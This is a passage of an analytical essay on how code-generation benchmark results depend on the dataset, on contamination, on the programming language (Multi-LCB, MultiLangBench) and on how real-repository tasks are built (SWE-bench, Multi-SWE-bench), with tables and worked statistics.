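HumanEval and RosettaCode mostly contain general exercises, such as sorting a list or finding prime factors. In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,454 Python functions from public projects in six fields. The average pass@1 was 82.44% for computation (mostly numerical and data-processing code), 37.50% for code that deals with the operating system and 33.08% for cryptography. Reference solutions were of broadly similar length across these fields, and somewhat longer for computation, so length doesn't explain the gap.

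An overall score on such a dataset depends heavily on its mix of fields. Computation accounts for 1,705 of the 2,454 functions. The same model answers give an average pass@1 of about 72.7% if every function counts equally, but 53.4% if every field counts equally, which is how Zhu and colleagues calculated it.

The order of the fields was similar across models, since every model did best at computation and far worse at cryptography and system code. GPT-4o-mini came first or joint first in all six fields, but the ranking of the models below it varied more from field to field. Microsoft's Phi-3 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 8 points in computation and led it by 10 in system code, although that lead could be partly chance because there were only 100 system functions.

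Even the finding about cryptography depends on the dataset. Models had done well on cryptography in an earlier benchmark, BigCodeBench. Zhu and colleagues explain that BigCodeBench tests whether models can call existing cryptographic functions, whereas their benchmark tests whether models can write them, which can be quite a different skill. In one of their tasks, recovering the secret primes behind an encryption key, GPT-4o-mini tried to take a square root with ordinary decimal arithmetic, which fails on numbers that large.

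*DevBench* (2026) shows that results can also differ between kinds of coding work. It compares 54 combinations of model and language on tasks in six categories. The rank correlation between success at using a library and success at understanding what code is for was only 0.16. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The highest correlation between any two categories was 0.74.

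### Contamination

Once hand-written problems are published, models can train on them, so a benchmark can get easier over time without any change to its tasks. *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini in eight languages on nearly all the exercises on Codewars, a site where programmers solve each other's puzzles. The roughly 14,300 exercises were graded from rank 8, the easiest, to rank 1. The model did better than human users on the two easiest ranks and solved nothing at the two hardest. It also did better on older exercises. About 38,500 public GitHub repositories mention Codewars, and many of them presumably contain solutions.

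To separate these influences, Barbero Jiménez trained a simple statistical model to predict whether GPT-4o-mini would solve an exercise. The inputs included the exercise's rank and age, the number of people who had completed it, and the programming language. Inputs related to difficulty accounted for 46.6% of the inputs' total contribution to the predictions, those related to leaked solutions for 37.4%, and those related to language for 16%.

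The 37.4% is leakage's estimated share of the influence on another model's predictions, which were right only about 75% of the time. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini had memorised over a third of its correct answers. The evidence of leakage is also indirect, consisting only of an exercise's age and how many people had solved it. People solve easy exercises more often, so part of the leakage share could reflect difficulty. Newer exercises may also be harder, since people scored lower on them too. But GPT-4o-mini's scores fell more steeply than people's, as we would expect from contamination.

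RosettaCode has the same weakness, since Alderson used a copy from GitHub, where developers collect training data. The training data for StarCoder 2, an openly documented code model from 2024, probably also included Rosetta Code directly, as one of several small collections of problems added to code from public repositories.

This doesn't affect Alderson's count, since no model wrote the programs, but it could well affect Kjellberg's study. A model that remembers a C solution will tend to produce a program that compiles first time, which leaves the compiler loop nothing to fix. On unfamiliar tasks, the loop would have more failures to work on, but they might also be harder to repair. It isn't clear which effect would matter more.

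Luu's tasks could also be contaminated. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a decoder but not from remembering one, and the official zstd software is open source and written in C. Pandoc is written in Haskell, so if the results had depended mainly on what agents remembered, Haskell would probably have stood out on the Pandoc task. But Luu saw no sign that powerful languages like Haskell do better on either task.

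*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) looks for memorisation by making small changes to the input and measuring how much the output changes. Most of its models coped well with basic code generation, but all of them had trouble with MBPP, and all were more sensitive to these changes when writing tests than when writing code. This suggests that a contamination check on one dataset can't rule out contamination in another.

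### Why scores on different benchmarks still agree

Although a dataset can affect a result in many ways, different benchmarks mostly agree about which models are good. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks meant to measure capabilities, two meant to measure different things often agreed as well as two meant to measure the same thing.

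This is good evidence that a model that does much better than another on one benchmark will usually do better on the next. It says much less about two models of similar strength. Suppose that a model's score is the sum of its general ability, which varies between models with a standard deviation of σ<sub>g</sub>, and a part that is specific to that model on that benchmark, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>s</sub>. The expected correlation between two benchmarks is then

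$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

If σ<sub>g</sub> were 20 points and σ<sub>s</sub> were 10 (invented figures), *r* would be 400/500, or 0.80, which is about what Epoch AI found within categories. Among models of nearly equal ability, with σ<sub>g</sub> = 3, the same benchmarks would have a correlation of 9/109, or 0.08. If the specific parts are normally distributed, a model with 40 points more general ability would lead on more than 99% of benchmarks, but one with 3 points more would lead on only about 58%.

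Epoch AI also notes that some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models years apart come out in the same order on almost any test. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captures about half the variation in a larger set of scores, so the order of models with similar capability could easily change from one benchmark to another.

Models do rank differently on different benchmarks. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. Kimi K2 came fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B came ninth and sixth. *EDIT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of code editing, reports a correlation of only 0.24 with another editing benchmark and 0.32 with SWE-bench. Each correlation is based on 17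 models, so the true values could be near zero or above 0.6.

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 95% of the variation on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Yet two tests of the same skill, rating how serious a software flaw is, ranked the same ten models quite differently, and they also extracted and marked the answers differently. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of scoring directly with eight systems that had entered two benchmarks for speeding up code. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.45, which rose to 0.76 when the second benchmark's unchanged outputs were scored by a rule like the first's.

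A correlation across models doesn't measure how a technique affects any one of them. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, studied seven models that other teams had trained further on records of agents fixing software problems. This training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. The study tested them on LiveCodeBench and on three new kinds of task built from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Django tasks were to write a missing method, complete a half-written one, or repair a broken one. After the further training, the models did worse than the originals in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10.

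The table shows four of the models, with scores in per cent. Skywork-SWE is Qwen2.5-Coder 32B after the extra training.

| Model | SWE-bench | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
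| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 | 27.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder beats its smaller sibling in every column, so their ranking generalises. Qwen3 beats Qwen2.5-Coder 32B by 16 points on SWE-bench but trails it by almost 17 at completing methods. The extra training added 31 points on SWE-bench, but elsewhere its effect ranged from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 5.6.

Shibaev and colleagues ran each test once, so the small changes could be noise, and the largest drops came from a model that often failed to follow the instructions. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a 31-point gain that nearly disappears on other tasks, some from the same project. Training a model for one benchmark is also more likely than giving it a compiler to produce a gain limited to that benchmark. But the compiler loop is a method too, so the agreement between benchmarks is no reason to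 expect Kjellberg's gains to hold on another dataset.

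## Does a result in one programming language hold in another?

Two datasets usually differ in many ways at once, but researchers can isolate the effect of the programming language by posing the same tasks in Python and in Rust. A benchmark built this way is called a parallel benchmark, and not every multi-language benchmark is parallel. McEval (2024) covers 40 languages but has different tasks for each, so a model that does worse in Rust than in Python may have faced harder Rust tasks.

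### Translating a Python benchmark

In 2022, two teams built parallel benchmarks by translating Python ones. MultiPL-E covers HumanEval and MBPP in 18 other languages, and MBXP, by researchers at Amazon, covers MBPP in more than ten. Nobody has to translate the solutions, since the model writes those, but the prompts and tests have to change. Take HumanEval's task of adding up the odd numbers in even positions. A C++ version takes roughly four steps:

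1. Rewrite the function's first line. Python's `def solution(lst)` doesn't mention types, but a C++ compiler needs to know that the function takes a list of whole numbers (a "vector") and returns a whole number.
2. Turn the English description into a C++ comment, swap Python's terms for C++ ones, and rewrite the examples in C++ notation.
3. Rewrite the tests. In Python, one short line checks that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. In C++ the test has to build the vector, call the function and compare the result.
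4. Compile the model's function together with the tests, and run the program.

MultiPL-E does the first three steps automatically, using a small translation program for each language. MBXP also rewrites the function's first line and generates new tests for each language. The third step can be awkward. For example, Python can check in one line that a function for binomial coefficients returns 10 for the inputs 5 and 2, but the same check takes several lines in Java (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-LCB*).

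Every language needs its own translator, and a bug in one translator looks like a weakness of the models in that language. Luu had the same problem with his test setup. Some tasks also don't translate well. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes a list of "any python values" and keeps only the whole numbers. This is natural in Python, but in a language where a list normally holds values of one declared type, a translator has to invent a type that can hold anything, and the task becomes an exercise in handling that type.

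In early results on MultiPL-E, Codex matched or exceeded its Python performance in several other languages.

### Programs that read and write text

Multi-LCB (Ivanova et al., ICLR) avoids most of the translation. It extends LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, from Python to 12 languages. Programs for AtCoder and Codeforces read input and print answers as plain text, so the same tests work for any language. For the binomial function, the input would be the line "5 2" and the correct output "10".

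LeetCode problems ask for a function instead, so the team wrote a converter for them. It separates list items with spaces. For a table of numbers, it writes the number of rows, then each row on its own line, so the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 become the three lines "2", "1 2 3" and "4 5 6". The converter applies the same rules to the examples in the prompt and to the hidden tests. The only parts that change with the language are the opening instruction ("You are an expert Python programmer"), the label on the code block, and the command that compiles or runs the program.

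The contest sites accept answers in many languages, so their problems shouldn't depend on features of any one language. Ivanova and colleagues checked about 500 tasks by hand and found none where language-specific features caused inconsistencies. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) builds a related benchmark from only the LiveCodeBench tasks that were already in text form, and adds rarer languages such as Lua, OCaml and Fortran.

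Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that the text format has a drawback. A program now has to parse its input before it can start on the problem, and a model can fail because it misreads the format. Parsing is easier in some languages than in others. Every language also has the same limit of six seconds per test, which probably favours fast ones such as C++ over Python.

The team checked its Python scores against 17 published LiveCodeBench scores for the same models and found an average difference of between 3 and 4 points. It concludes that the conversion doesn't make the Python tasks harder, but 16 of its 17 scores were lower than the published ones, by as much as 8.6 points for Qwen3 8B. Different settings or the new format could equally explain this. Either way, the shift is small compared with most gaps between languages.

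### Scores in 12 languages

The main results cover 22 openly available models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Two of them ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 24 sets of scores. The tasks date from February to May 2025, and each score is the average pass@1 over ten runs. For most of the models, scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. Five of the 24 sets show how differently models can behave:

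| Model | Python | C++ | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
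| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, writes Rust as well as Python. But Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B solves almost two thirds of the problems in Python and almost none in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solves far fewer problems than Nemotron in Python but nearly nine times as many in Rust.

The hardest language differs between models. Among the three strongest models, Qwen3 did worst in Rust, DeepSeek-R1 in Go and GPT-OSS in Scala. DeepSeek-R1 was almost 5 points behind GPT-OSS in Python but 8 points ahead in Scala.

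Some of the low scores probably don't reflect skill in the language. Qwen2.5-Coder scores 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so a model that can write one can write the other. The JavaScript score more likely reflects some recurring mistake, perhaps in how the model reads the input. Nemotron's 2.8% in Rust could mean that it can't write Rust, or that it often answers in Python, as many of Kjellberg's models did when the prompt asked for C.

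Ivanova and colleagues conclude that models are consistently biased towards Python. In 23 of the 24 sets, the Python score is higher than the model's average over all 12 languages. But much of the Python advantage comes from four models with very large gaps: the two Nemotron models, and two small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. The table shows the average score in each language with and without these four models.

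| Language | All 24 sets | Without the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 48% | 47% |
| Java | 44% | 46% |
| C++ | 43% | 46% |
| C# | 40% | 42% |
| Ruby | 39% | 41% |
| PHP | 38% | 43% |
| Kotlin | 38% | 42% |
| JavaScript | 36% | 40% |
| TypeScript | 35% | 40% |
| Go | 33% | 37% |
| Rust | 33% | 38% |
| Scala | 29% | 33% |

Without the four models, Python's lead over C++ shrinks from 4 points to 1, and its lead over Rust from 15 to 9. These four were chosen in hindsight because they have the most extreme gaps, so the right-hand column understates the bias of the whole group. Still, the five models with the highest overall averages all scored 1 to 2 points higher in C++ than in Python. For strong models, Python results are a good guide to results in C++ and Java, but a less reliable guide to results in Go, Rust and Scala.

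### Does the best Python model win in Rust?

Someone who wants a model for a Rust project may care less about the scores than about which model is best. If only Python results are available, the obvious choice is the model that leads in Python. The table ranks the six best Python models in both languages:

| Model | Python score | Python rank | Rust score | Rust rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
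| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 74.0 | 1 | 47.7 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.1 | 2 | 70.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 3 | 63.1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 64.4 | 4 | 2.8 | 6 | −2 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 64.0 | 5 | 51.7 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 6 | 61.9 | 3 | 3 |

For *n* models with differences in rank *d*, and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

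Here the squared rank differences add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/210, or about 0.09. Among these six models, the Python ranking barely helps predict the Rust ranking.

Qwen3 235B, the best model in Python, would have been a poor choice for Rust. It leads GPT-OSS 120B by 2.9 points in Python, which is within the variation between runs, but trails it by 22.8 points in Rust, which is larger than that variation. The gap between the two models therefore changes by 25.7 points from one language to the other (the interaction). How well a Python result holds also depends on the other language. The same six models have a rank correlation of about 0.81 between Python and C++, where Nemotron's fall is the only big change.

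But 0.09 makes the agreement between Python and Rust look worse than it is, partly because the fourth, fifth and sixth models are within 0.8 points of each other in Python. Their order there is close to arbitrary, and it happens to be the one that agrees least with Rust. If the three had finished in the reverse order, with Nemotron sixth, the correlation would be 0.43. Any correlation between rankings of only six models is also very uncertain. Two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4.

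A narrow top group also leaves out most of the differences that a ranking could capture. The group's six Python scores lie within about 10 points, while the scores of all 24 sets range from 17.2% to 74.0%. The rank correlation between Python and Rust is 0.62 across all 24 sets and 0.85 without the two Nemotron models. Between Python and C++ it is 0.91 with all 24 sets. The formula for two benchmarks in the previous section predicts this pattern.

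The correlation in the top group is still low without Nemotron, at −0.10 for the other five models. So a Python ranking can usually separate a strong model from a weak one for use in Rust, but it isn't a good basis for choosing among the strong ones.

### Contamination in several languages

Contamination could distort a comparison of languages even when the tasks are identical. Contest participants publish their solutions, mostly in a few popular languages. A model that has seen a C++ solution to a problem could repeat it in C++, but would have to translate it for Scala. This would inflate its C++ score more than its Scala score, so part of the gap between them would be due to memorisation.

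To check for contamination, Ivanova and colleagues plotted the ten best models' monthly scores against the dates of the tasks. Scores were higher on older tasks and fell in steps at the models' training cutoffs. Steps at those dates point to contamination, whereas harder recent problems could explain a gradual decline. The main results therefore use only tasks from February 2025 onwards, out of the benchmark's 1,055.

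According to the abstract, contamination also differs between languages. The monthly plot can't show this because it averages all 12 languages. A stronger test would plot each language separately and check whether the steps are larger in Python and C++ than in Scala or Rust.

The date filter may not have removed all the contamination either. The training cutoffs are estimates, and some models came out after the tasks did. The DeepSeek-R1 version is from the end of May 2025 and the Qwen3 Thinking models are from July. Qwen3 235B scores between 73.9% and 75.8% in Python, C++ and Java but 47.7% in Rust, which is roughly the pattern leaked contest solutions would produce. But a model trained more in those three languages would show the same pattern, and GPT-OSS 120B gets almost the same score in Rust as in C++ on these problems.

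### One database in 20 languages

Multi-LCB covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and its tasks are short contest problems. MultiLangBench, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, tests a current model on a larger task. "Low-resource" languages, such as COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, have less code and documentation for models to learn from. In each of 20 languages, the model has to build a database engine from scratch that is compatible with SQLite, a widely used small database.

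According to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, the model passed an average of 87.4% of the tests across 20 languages. The average doesn't show how well the model did in any one language, so a company with a system in COBOL needs the COBOL score. A model could average 87.4% by passing 92% of the tests in 19 languages and none in the twentieth. At most five languages can be below 50%, because with six, even perfect scores in the other 14 would leave the average under 85%.

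The score also isn't comparable with those on Multi-LCB, because a test pass rate gives partial credit. Under pass@1, a database engine that passed 87% of its tests would count as a failure.

MultiLangBench covers more languages than Multi-LCB but has a single task, so it can't separate a model's skill in a language from how well that language suits writing a database. The choice of task can matter a lot. In Luu's zstd experiment, most of the Clojure programs failed because they used a conversion that rejects some byte values, and many other programs would never have used that conversion. A database that reads and writes binary files could expose the same kind of problem, and a web server or a payroll program would expose others. Models may also remember a lot about SQLite, whose C source code is public. This could help in every language, though probably most in those close to C.

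### Training data

The usual explanation for gaps between languages on identical tasks is that models have seen more code in some languages than in others. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, observe that models write much better code in languages that are well represented in their training data. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, since popular languages also have better documentation and more stable tools. But the team also translated training examples from well-represented languages into rarer ones such as Lua, OCaml and Racket, used tests to discard bad translations, and trained models further on the rest. The models got better at the rarer languages, which is direct evidence that a lack of examples was part of the problem.

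The amount of public code in a language can't fully explain the differences between languages, because JavaScript is one of the most common languages in public code, but in Multi-LCB it averages below C#, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin. Formatting mistakes like Qwen2.5-Coder's may account for some of this. The kind of code probably matters too. People mostly write JavaScript for websites, while competitive programmers prefer C++, Java and Python, the three languages with the highest averages. If so, the languages would rank differently on tasks about web pages.

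Later training seems to matter at least as much as the initial training on public code. Developers usually train a model further on selected tasks, often ones where a program can check the answer. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues argue that this later training is also a bottleneck, because each new language seems to need its own datasets and test programs. Most existing ones are in Python. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the Nemotron models' gaps to a lack of explicit training in several languages, and they suspect that training for reasoning relies especially heavily on Python.

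Alibaba's July 2025 update to its Qwen3 235B reasoning model improved scores by different amounts in different languages. The Python score rose by 15.1 points, from 58.9% to 74.0%. The Scala score rose by 24.0 points, Rust by 7.0 and Ruby by only 2.8. The two versions are the same size, so the unequal gains probably come from differences in the later training, though Alibaba may have changed other things.

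### The strictness of the compiler

Python runs a program that contains type errors and stops only if it reaches one. The Rust compiler rejects such a program before it runs, and also enforces ownership, a set of rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that compilation and ownership make some languages harder for models, and Rust's low average seems consistent with this.

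A strict compiler can lower pass@1 only by rejecting programs that would otherwise have passed the tests, since rejecting a program that would have failed them anyway doesn't change the score. So strictness should lower pass@1 by less than the share of programs that fail to compile, at least where a model gets one attempt and no feedback.

The scores don't support strictness as a general cause either. In Multi-LCB, the three dynamic languages other than Python (Ruby, PHP and JavaScript) average 38%, and the eight static ones average 37%. JavaScript and TypeScript, which differ mainly in their types, are less than a point apart, although this is weak evidence because some tools run TypeScript without checking the types. Java and C++, both stricter than Python, come second and third.

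A language's strictness may matter more for weaker models. In the original Qwen3 reasoning models, the Rust score was 44% of the Python score at 8 billion parameters, 59% at 14 billion and 70% at 32 billion. The ratio was no higher at 235 billion. Small models may know the algorithm but make slips that Python allows and Rust doesn't, or they may have less capacity to learn languages that are rare in their training data. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations, but counting how many of the failed Rust programs didn't compile would help.

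GPT-OSS's Rust and Python scores were within 2 points of each other for the 120-billion-parameter model at both levels of effort, and for the 20-billion-parameter model at medium effort. A model with enough practice in Rust apparently loses few correct solutions to the language's strict compiler.

### Tasks that suit Python

A translated benchmark also carries over its authors' assumptions. HumanEval's problems are ones a Python programmer would think of, such as manipulating lists and strings with operations that Python makes easy. *SwiftEval* (2025) examined translations into Swift, Apple's language for writing apps. It found flaws in the Swift parts of MultiPL-E and HumanEval-XL, another translated version of HumanEval, and considered them serious enough to make those parts unsuitable for judging how well models write Swift. It then tested 44 models on 28 new handwritten problems. Scores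 dropped markedly on the problems that required Swift-specific features, and smaller models had the largest drops.

These problems have no Python equivalent, so the drop isn't the kind of gap between languages that Multi-LCB measures. Problems that need Swift's own features may also be harder. But the result suggests that translated tasks overstate how well models write Swift, because such tasks leave out much of what is distinctive about the language.

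Multi-LCB's text format removes the clumsy translations, but a task with the same input and output in 12 languages still has to avoid whatever makes each language different. A Rust programmer spends time on ownership across large data structures, and a Kotlin programmer on Android's libraries, but a contest problem that reads a few numbers and prints one requires little of either. A parallel benchmark is therefore the best way to compare languages on what they have in common, but it is a poor test of how well a model does the work that people chose a particular language for.

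## Why do scores fall on real repositories in other languages?

Contest problems can be the same in every language, but most programming work is changing existing software, which is kept in a repository, a project's code files and the history of their changes. The web framework Django, for example, is written in Python and has no Rust version with the same bugs. A benchmark of real repositories therefore can't set the same tasks in every language, so any comparison of languages on it also compares different tasks. In 2025 such comparisons showed very large gaps in Python's favour, and the languages themselves seem to account for only part of them.

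### How a bug report becomes a task

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from GitHub. A project's users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. Developers propose solutions as sets of code changes called pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. Pull requests often add tests for the new behaviour.

Suppose a user of a date library reports that it prints "in 1 days" instead of "in 1 day" (an invented example), and a developer fixes this. Turning the fix into a task takes four steps:

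1. Find the merged pull request that resolved the issue, and check that it changed at least one test file.
2. Separate its test changes from its other changes, which serve as the reference solution.
3. Restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
4. Run the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the reference solution as well. The new test for "in 1 day" fails the first time and passes the second, which makes it a "fail-to-pass" test. An old test for "in 2 days" passes both times, which makes it a "pass-to-pass" test.

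If no test goes from failing to passing, the builders drop the pull request. Otherwise the model receives the issue and the restored repository, usually through a scaffold, but not the new tests. It resolves the issue only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests then pass. Its resolved rate is the share of issues it resolves.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench were filtered from about 90,000 pull requests. OpenAI then had 93 software engineers check 1,699 of these tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, to produce the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The engineers also estimated how long each fix would take, so the Python issues have difficulty labels.

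### Multi-SWE-bench

In April 2025 a team at ByteDance applied the same method to other languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Its later conference version adds the 500 Python issues of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 2,132 issues in eight languages. Sixty-eight expert annotators checked the issues and sorted them into three levels of difficulty.

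The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, with a version of the open-source scaffold OpenHands adapted to the new languages. It resolved 52.2% of the Python issues. Of the seven new languages, it did best in Java, where it resolved 21.9% of the issues, compared with 15.9% in Rust and 2.2% in TypeScript. Much stronger models have come out since, but these scores are still the usual evidence that coding agents do far worse outside Python.

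### Adjusting for difficulty

The Rust issues were harder on average than the Python ones. About 20% of the Rust issues were at the hardest level, compared with 9% in Python, where the hardest level means a person would need more than an hour. So some of the 36-point gap between the two languages would exist even if the model wrote Rust as well as it writes Python.

One way to measure this part is to take the model's resolved rate at each level in Python and apply it to Rust's mix of levels:

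| Difficulty | Python issues | Resolved in Python | Rust issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 194 | 71.65% | 66 |
| Medium | 261 | 44.83% | 126 |
| Hard | 45 | 11.11% | 47 |
| All | 500 | 52.2% | 239 |

$$\frac{66 \times 71.65 + 126 \times 44.83 + 47 \times 11.11}{239} \approx 45.6$$

A model that did as well on Rust issues as on equally difficult Python issues would have resolved 45.6% of the Rust issues. Difficulty therefore explains 6.6 points (52.2 − 45.6) of the 36-point drop. The other 30 or so need another explanation.

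Adjusting for difficulty is inexact because the levels are coarse. "Medium" covers fixes expected to take anywhere from 15 minutes to an hour, so a typical medium Rust issue could be harder than a typical medium Python issue. Different people also labelled the Rust and Python issues. If the Rust annotators expected fixes to take longer because Rust is a demanding language, the adjustment removes some of the effect of the language as well as the effect of the task.

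Finer labels are unlikely to close the gap, though. If the model solved Rust issues at its Python rate for each difficulty level, about 86% of them would have to be hard and the rest medium to produce its score of 15.9%. No mix of levels could explain the TypeScript score, because even if every issue were hard, the Python rates would predict 11.1%, five times what the model achieved.

### One project standing in for a language

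Of the 428 Go issues in Multi-SWE-bench, 397 come from a single repository, GitHub's command-line program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Go score of 7.5% is therefore mostly its score on that program. Other Go projects might be much easier or harder for it.

Issues from one project share a build process, a style of testing and a set of conventions, so a model that fails on one of them is more likely to fail on the next. Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem with interviews in one neighbourhood. If a benchmark has *n* issues, of which *n<sub>j</sub>* come from project *j*, and ρ is the correlation between results on two issues from the same project, the benchmark is worth roughly this many independent issues:

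$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j n_j^2$$

Here *m* is the number of benchmark issues that come from the same project as a given issue, averaged over all issues. Suppose ρ is 0.1, an invented but modest figure. For the Go issues, *m* is about 368, so the 428 issues give about as much information about Go projects in general as 11 independent issues would. Rust-SWE-bench, a newer benchmark with 500 issues from 34 Rust projects, has an *m* of about 29. At the same ρ, its issues give about as much information about Rust projects as 132 independent issues would.

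Java has a similar problem. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that 38 of the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench come from Logstash, a program for processing log files. The Kozuchi agent resolved none of the 38, and 32 of them had not been resolved by any other system listed. A system that resolved half of the remaining Java issues and none from Logstash would score 35% instead of 50%. Logstash makes up 30% of the Java issues, a share that would be hard to defend as representative of the Java code people write.

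SWE-bench Verified is lopsided too, since Django supplies almost half of its issues. Python's higher score may partly mean that models know Django well.

### Larger changes, scaffolds and contamination

Fixes in other languages are often larger. The average reference solution in SWE-bench Verified edits 14.3 lines. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 139.9 lines for Rust-SWE-bench. A few large changes inflate that average (the largest edits 15,449 lines), but the median is still 40.5. The Rust fixes also touch more files. They may be longer partly because Rust needs more explicit types and error handling, and partly because 27% of the tasks are new features.

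The scaffolds of the time also favoured Python, because their developers had mostly built them to do well on SWE-bench. Several first searched for the faulty code with a Python-only parser. Adapting them to Rust or TypeScript meant replacing such parts, and the replacements may have been worse.

Contamination may also have raised the Python scores, since the SWE-bench issues and their fixes had been public for years. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which models could name the faulty file from the issue text alone. Nobody knows how many points this added. The issues in other languages were public too, so any contamination advantage for Python depends on how much of each project the model remembered.

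### Three Rust scores for one model

If Rust itself caused most of the 36-point gap, then the same model should do badly on any set of Rust issues. Kabir Khandpur (2025), in *SWE-bench Multilingual*, provides a test of this. He worked with the SWE-bench team to build a benchmark of 300 issues in nine languages from 42 repositories, and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it with SWE-agent, another scaffold. The model resolved 43% of the issues, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. But Rust was its best language:

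| Rust issues from | Number of issues | Projects | Scaffold | Resolved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 43 | 7 | SWE-agent | 58.1% |
| Rust-SWE-bench | 500 | 34 | SWE-agent | 15.0% |
| Rust-SWE-bench | 500 | 34 | OpenHands | 21.2% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 239 | 10 | OpenHands | 15.9% |

The first two rows have the same model, scaffold and language, but their scores differ by 43 points, which is more than the gap between Python and Rust in Multi-SWE-bench. The 58.1% comes from only 43 issues, so it is uncertain by about 15 points either way, but that is far too little to explain the difference. Spending doesn't explain it either, since Khandpur stopped each of the higher-scoring runs at $2.50, while the runs on Rust-SWE-bench cost $3.48 on average.

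The most likely reason is the choice of issues. Khandpur rejected vague issues, pull requests that covered several issues, and tests that would rule out valid solutions. He says this naturally selects small changes, and the median fix in his benchmark is 10 lines. But the size of the fix can't fully explain the scores, because his Rust fixes were longer than average and the model still did best on them.

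In his figures, scores also vary a lot between projects in the same language. The model resolved all five issues from Nushell, a command-line shell written in Rust, but only two of seven from Ruff, a Python code checker also written in Rust. In Go, it resolved 13 of 42 issues (31%). Without the web server Caddy, where it resolved only 2 of 14, its Go score would have been 39%.

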